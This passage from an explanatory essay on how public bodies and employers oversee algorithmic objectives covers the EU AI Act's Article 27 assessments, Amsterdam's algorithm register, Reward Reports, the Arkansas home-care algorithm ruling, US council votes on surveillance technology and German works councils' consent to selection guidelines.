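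Article 27 of the EU's AI Act places a similar duty on public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI to assess creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. Before first using a high-risk AI system, they must describe how and how often they will use it, which groups it is likely to affect, what specific harms it could cause, how people will oversee it, and what they will do if something goes wrong.

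They must then notify a national supervisory authority of the results, but they do not have to wait for permission. The Act's preamble suggests involving representatives of affected groups where appropriate, but Article 27 does not require it. The duty falls on the organisation that uses the system, which may have bought it from a company that chose the target and weights years earlier.

No organisation has to complete one of these assessments yet. The duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed it in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026) records that Parliament approved the amendments on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the amendments are in force, and the rules for the uses listed in the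 Act's Annex III, which include decisions on public benefits, now start on 2 December 2027.

EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) reports that the assessment survived pressure to weaken or abolish it. EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, is more worried about a provision that lets organisations refer to the data protection assessments they already have to write. This would avoid duplication, but a data protection assessment could miss harms that have little to do with personal data, such as an unfair threshold. Fazlioglu's *Rewriting the rules of AI* lists the "greater allowances" for these assessments among the significant reforms.

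How useful the assessments are will depend largely on the template in the guidelines that the European Commission is preparing. Article 27 does not explicitly require organisations to state the target, the alternatives that developers rejected or the errors expected at each threshold. If the template required these details, the assessments could give approving bodies the information that Cnaf's working group failed to get.

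The Netherlands has already tried its own human-rights assessment, called FRAIA (IAMA in Dutch). The Government of the Netherlands' *FRAIA pilot report* (2024) recommended exploring whether and how to align it with Article 27, and clarifying how it relates to public bodies' other assessments. It also suggested more coordination between bodies, since several municipalities may use the same algorithm. Joint assessments would save work, but each council could still need to make its own decision on the threshold, because the harm from a wrongful investigation depends on what local officials do next.

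### Blank fields in the Dutch register

The Dutch national algorithm register has a field where public bodies can list the impact assessments they have done. The Municipality of Amsterdam had 61 entries in the register, most of them last updated in September 2025. The field was blank in more than half of these 61 entries.

| Amsterdam's category | Entries | Field blank | Share blank |
|---|---|---|---|
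| Impactful algorithms | 32 | 11 | 34% |
| Other algorithms | 29 | 22 | 76% |
| All | 61 | 33 | 54% |

Many of the blanks are harmless, since few residents would demand a human-rights assessment of software that locates lampposts or models groundwater. Six of the 11 blanks among the "impactful" algorithms are for systems the city no longer uses. The other five include those for a system that compares faces to catch people who register under someone else's identity and one that looks for advertisements on buildings so the city can tax them.

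A blank field may mean that the city skipped the assessment or that staff did not list it, and a resident who consults the register can't tell which. These figures also cover only Amsterdam, which was among the first to publish a register, so its record may be better than that of municipalities that started later.

Most of the completed fields also contain little about objectives. Of the 28, 18 list only privacy documents, which mainly concern how the city handles personal data. Three list the Dutch human-rights assessment, including the entry for the abandoned Smart Check, which also had a privacy assessment and an ethics review. A system can therefore have every available assessment without anyone having decided whether its objective is acceptable.

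### Measured impacts and actual harms

Critics of impact assessment object to how impacts are defined, which is a more basic problem than incomplete forms. Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2021) argue in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* that assessors and the institutions around them define impacts, rather than simply discover them, in ways that make them possible to measure and manage. The resulting impacts can differ from the harm that people suffer. They then serve as a proxy for harm, much as health spending served as a proxy for health need in the American hospital algorithm.

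The Montreal AI Ethics Institute gives the example of a face recognition model whose developer allows accuracy to differ by at most 10% between young Black women and older white men. The figure does not measure the distress or financial loss of someone the system repeatedly fails to recognise. Suppose two banks use this model and stay within the limit. At one, a customer the camera rejects types in a password instead, while at the other she loses access to her account for a week. Both banks would report the same impact, although the second does far more harm.

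An organisation can meet all its duties and still choose a convenient measure, as Amsterdam's staff could have done with Smart Check. This would be harder if the people affected helped to define the impacts before anyone measured them. Data & Society's *Assembling Accountability* (2023) provides a framework of ten components for judging assessment schemes. It separates impacts from harms and redress, and describes how each component can fail.

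Governments have decades of experience with other impact assessments, such as those for regulation and the environment. The Scottish Government's *Impact assessment in governments*, a review of research, found that officials often do the minimum and that the assessments often fail to achieve their aims. Several European countries tended to start assessing regulations late. In the Netherlands, officials completed the assessment form when there was little room left to consider alternatives.

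The law professor Andrew Selbst, in *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021), accepts that companies will tend to shape a duty to assess impacts to suit their own interests. Companies know the most about their systems, so regulators have to rely on their cooperation, and managers may turn the assessment into an exercise in avoiding legal liability. Selbst still defends impact assessments because they produce documents from which regulators can learn how companies make decisions, even if the assessments never lead companies to change a system.

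Canada provides some evidence for this defence. William Tao, an immigration lawyer quoted by Kaye, criticises the assessment process, but he was surprised to find an extra document with the assessment of a model that sorts applications to an international youth work programme. It showed that travel history, medical requests and country of origin affected how the model categorised applicants. Tao and other lawyers had previously asked for such documents with little success. According to the OECD, officials also used the published assessments when they compiled Canada's AI register.

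A record is useful only if somebody has the time and expertise to read it and the power to act on it. Young and Kneese (2025), in *The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, describe a community-based assessment of a computer vision pilot in San José, California. A front-page newspaper article first reported the pilot while the assessment was still under way. Young and Kneese ask who should pay for such assessments and how organisations respond to the evidence. These are hard questions for a body of benefit recipients or patients, whose members may lack both the money to commission an assessment and the means to make an agency act on it.

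### Reward Reports

Canada's questionnaire could easily include a few questions about the objective. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposes a whole document about it, in which developers keep a public account of what a system optimises, why they chose it and how it changes. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and learns from a numerical reward, but the format can also describe other systems that developers keep updating.

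Gilbert and colleagues think that ordinary impact assessments come too early to be sufficient. An assessment may describe a system accurately at launch, but users then respond to it, their responses become new training data, and the developers adjust the reward. For example, a social network might promote posts likely to get many "likes", then switch after a year to promoting posts likely to get long comments. The switch would change how the network affects people, and the original assessment would describe an objective the network no longer had.

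A Reward Report describes how the developers built the reward, which alternatives were technically possible, and what evidence would show that their assumptions were wrong. It also identifies the other people whose interests the system involves and describes what part they will play in later versions of the report. A change log records each revision.

For the social network, an entry might explain that the developers adopted the new measure because users complained about trivial posts, and that they would reverse the change if reports of abuse rose by 10%. A committee could then approve the condition for reversal along with the objective. This would be a practical way to supervise a system that changes too often for a vote on every version. The format would be less informative about a reward model trained on preference data, because its developers can't fully list what it rewards.

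Few organisations seem to use Reward Reports. Gilbert and colleagues wrote one for BlenderBot 3, a chatbot from Meta, but none of them gave Meta as their affiliation, so the report is a demonstration by outsiders. They also wrote reports for a game-playing system, a film recommender and a traffic-control project, and opened a public repository where volunteers could add more. Large AI developers generally publish system cards, which describe a model's tests and risks, and in some cases a constitution or model specification. These documents include some of the same information as a Reward Report, but usually not which rewards the developer considered and rejected.

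### An algorithm without public notice in Arkansas

Such documents inform people without giving them a right to be heard. People do have that right when American agencies make new rules, because the agencies must take comments, but an agency can avoid this duty by continually adjusting a model. Abiri, drawing on work by the law professors Ryan Calo and Danielle Citron, calls this practice "rulemaking by model iteration". In an Arkansas case, a court treated such a model as a rule.

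Nurses in Arkansas used to decide how many hours of home care the state would pay for when a disabled or elderly person needed help with tasks such as washing and eating. In 2016 the state's Department of Human Services began using an algorithm instead. It sorted people into groups according to an assessment of their health and abilities, and each group had a set number of hours. *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care* (Colin Lecher, The Verge, 2018) describes how care for Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, fell from 56 hours a week to 32.

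Several people who had lost hours of care sued. In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), the state's supreme court upheld a temporary order that stopped the department from using the algorithm to cut their care. The department had not given the public the notice of the new method that state rulemaking law required. In 2018 a trial judge struck down the rule for the same reason.

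The law protected the public's right to be consulted, and the courts could refuse a rule only if the department had skipped that step. They did not decide how many hours of care a person with cerebral palsy needs, or whether the algorithm's groups made sense. The department remained free to publish the same method, take comments and adopt it. This protection is weaker than ratification, but it stopped a system that the people affected could not have stopped by complaining to the department.

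Public notice might also have improved the algorithm. Lecher reports that the software handled cerebral palsy incorrectly, which affected hundreds of people and mostly reduced their hours. Doctors or patients' groups could have found this mistake in a comment period, but only if the department had published the detailed rules, including what the software counts, as well as a general description.

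This case does not show how often courts reject algorithms on such grounds. To win such a case, someone has to discover that an algorithm made the decision, find a lawyer and show that the law required notice. The Arkansas plaintiffs had help from a legal aid organisation. The ruling is consistent with the argument that setting such numbers is policymaking, but it rests on state law and does not bind agencies elsewhere.

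### Council votes on surveillance technology

Some American cities require their departments to get approval from elected representatives before buying surveillance equipment. Since 2016, more than 20 local governments have passed ordinances on this equipment, many of them based on a model by the American Civil Liberties Union. Typically, a police force that wants licence plate readers, for instance, must publish a report on their likely effects and a policy for their use. The council then votes in public, and if it refuses, the police cannot buy them.

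This is ratification by elected councillors, but they mostly approve a technology, the purposes for which staff may use it, and rules on storing and sharing data. The policy may not include the confidence score at which the software reports a match. A council could therefore approve facial recognition for serious crimes and leave the main trade-off, between false matches and missed ones, to a supplier's default, like Rekognition's.

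Councillors can't ask about a system's threshold if neither they nor department staff know that it has one. In *Municipal surveillance regulation and algorithmic accountability* (2019), Meg Young, Michael Katell and P. M. Krafft studied Seattle's ordinance and those of five other cities. They found notable cases in which government staff did not recognise that a surveillance technology relied on algorithms or machine learning.

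No one keeps a national count of how often councils refuse approval. Some have refused a whole category of technology. San Francisco, for example, banned its own departments from using facial recognition in 2019. Others have approved a technology against their specialists' advice. In 2023, San Diego's Privacy Advisory Board voted against a police plan for streetlights with cameras and licence plate readers. Like the lung transplant committee, the board could not stop the decision, and the city council approved the plan that summer.

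A refusal rate would be hard to interpret. If a council approves every request, it may be failing to examine them, or departments may be withdrawing proposals they expect it to reject. A better measure would be how often proposals change between first publication and the final vote, and whether any of the changes concern error rates.

### Works councils and selection guidelines

German employment law comes closest to requiring affected people's consent to an objective. Employees can elect a works council to represent them to their employer. Under section 95 of the Works Constitution Act, an employer needs the council's consent for guidelines on whom to hire, transfer or dismiss. A 2021 amendment made clear that this also applies when the employer uses AI to draw up the guidelines. In workplaces with more than 500 employees, the council can demand guidelines even if the employer does not want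 any.

Works councils negotiated scoring formulas long before this amendment. German employers making redundancies must consider employees' age, length of service, dependants and disabilities, and many use a points system to compare staff on these criteria. The Federal Labour Court has held that such a system is a selection guideline and needs the council's consent. For example, an employer might propose one point for each year of service and two for each dependent child, and the council might insist on four per child.

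| | Years of service | Children | Points at two per child | Points at four per child |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee A | 15 | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| Employee B | 8 | 3 | 14 | 20 |

The employee with fewer points loses the job, so the council's amendment would protect B and put A at risk. Here the affected employees' representatives negotiate the actual weights, and they can calculate the result for every colleague before they agree. An employer that used a learned model would have to offer the representatives something comparable, such as the scores of past employees under several versions. The law helps somewhat by entitling a works council that has to assess AI to call in an expert, usually at the employer's expense.

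If the council refuses and the two sides can't agree, a conciliation board with equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair can decide for them. The chair has the deciding vote on the weights if the board is evenly split. The council's right to refuse also covers only certain uses of AI. In 2024 the Hamburg labour court rejected a works council's attempt to block the voluntary use of ChatGPT through employees' private accounts.

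Official statistics do not record how often works councils refuse their consent. Most negotiations take place inside companies, and a threat to refuse can change a proposal without a formal vote. Works councils also represent only the employer's current workers. Job applicants, who may be most affected by a hiring algorithm, cannot vote in works council elections.
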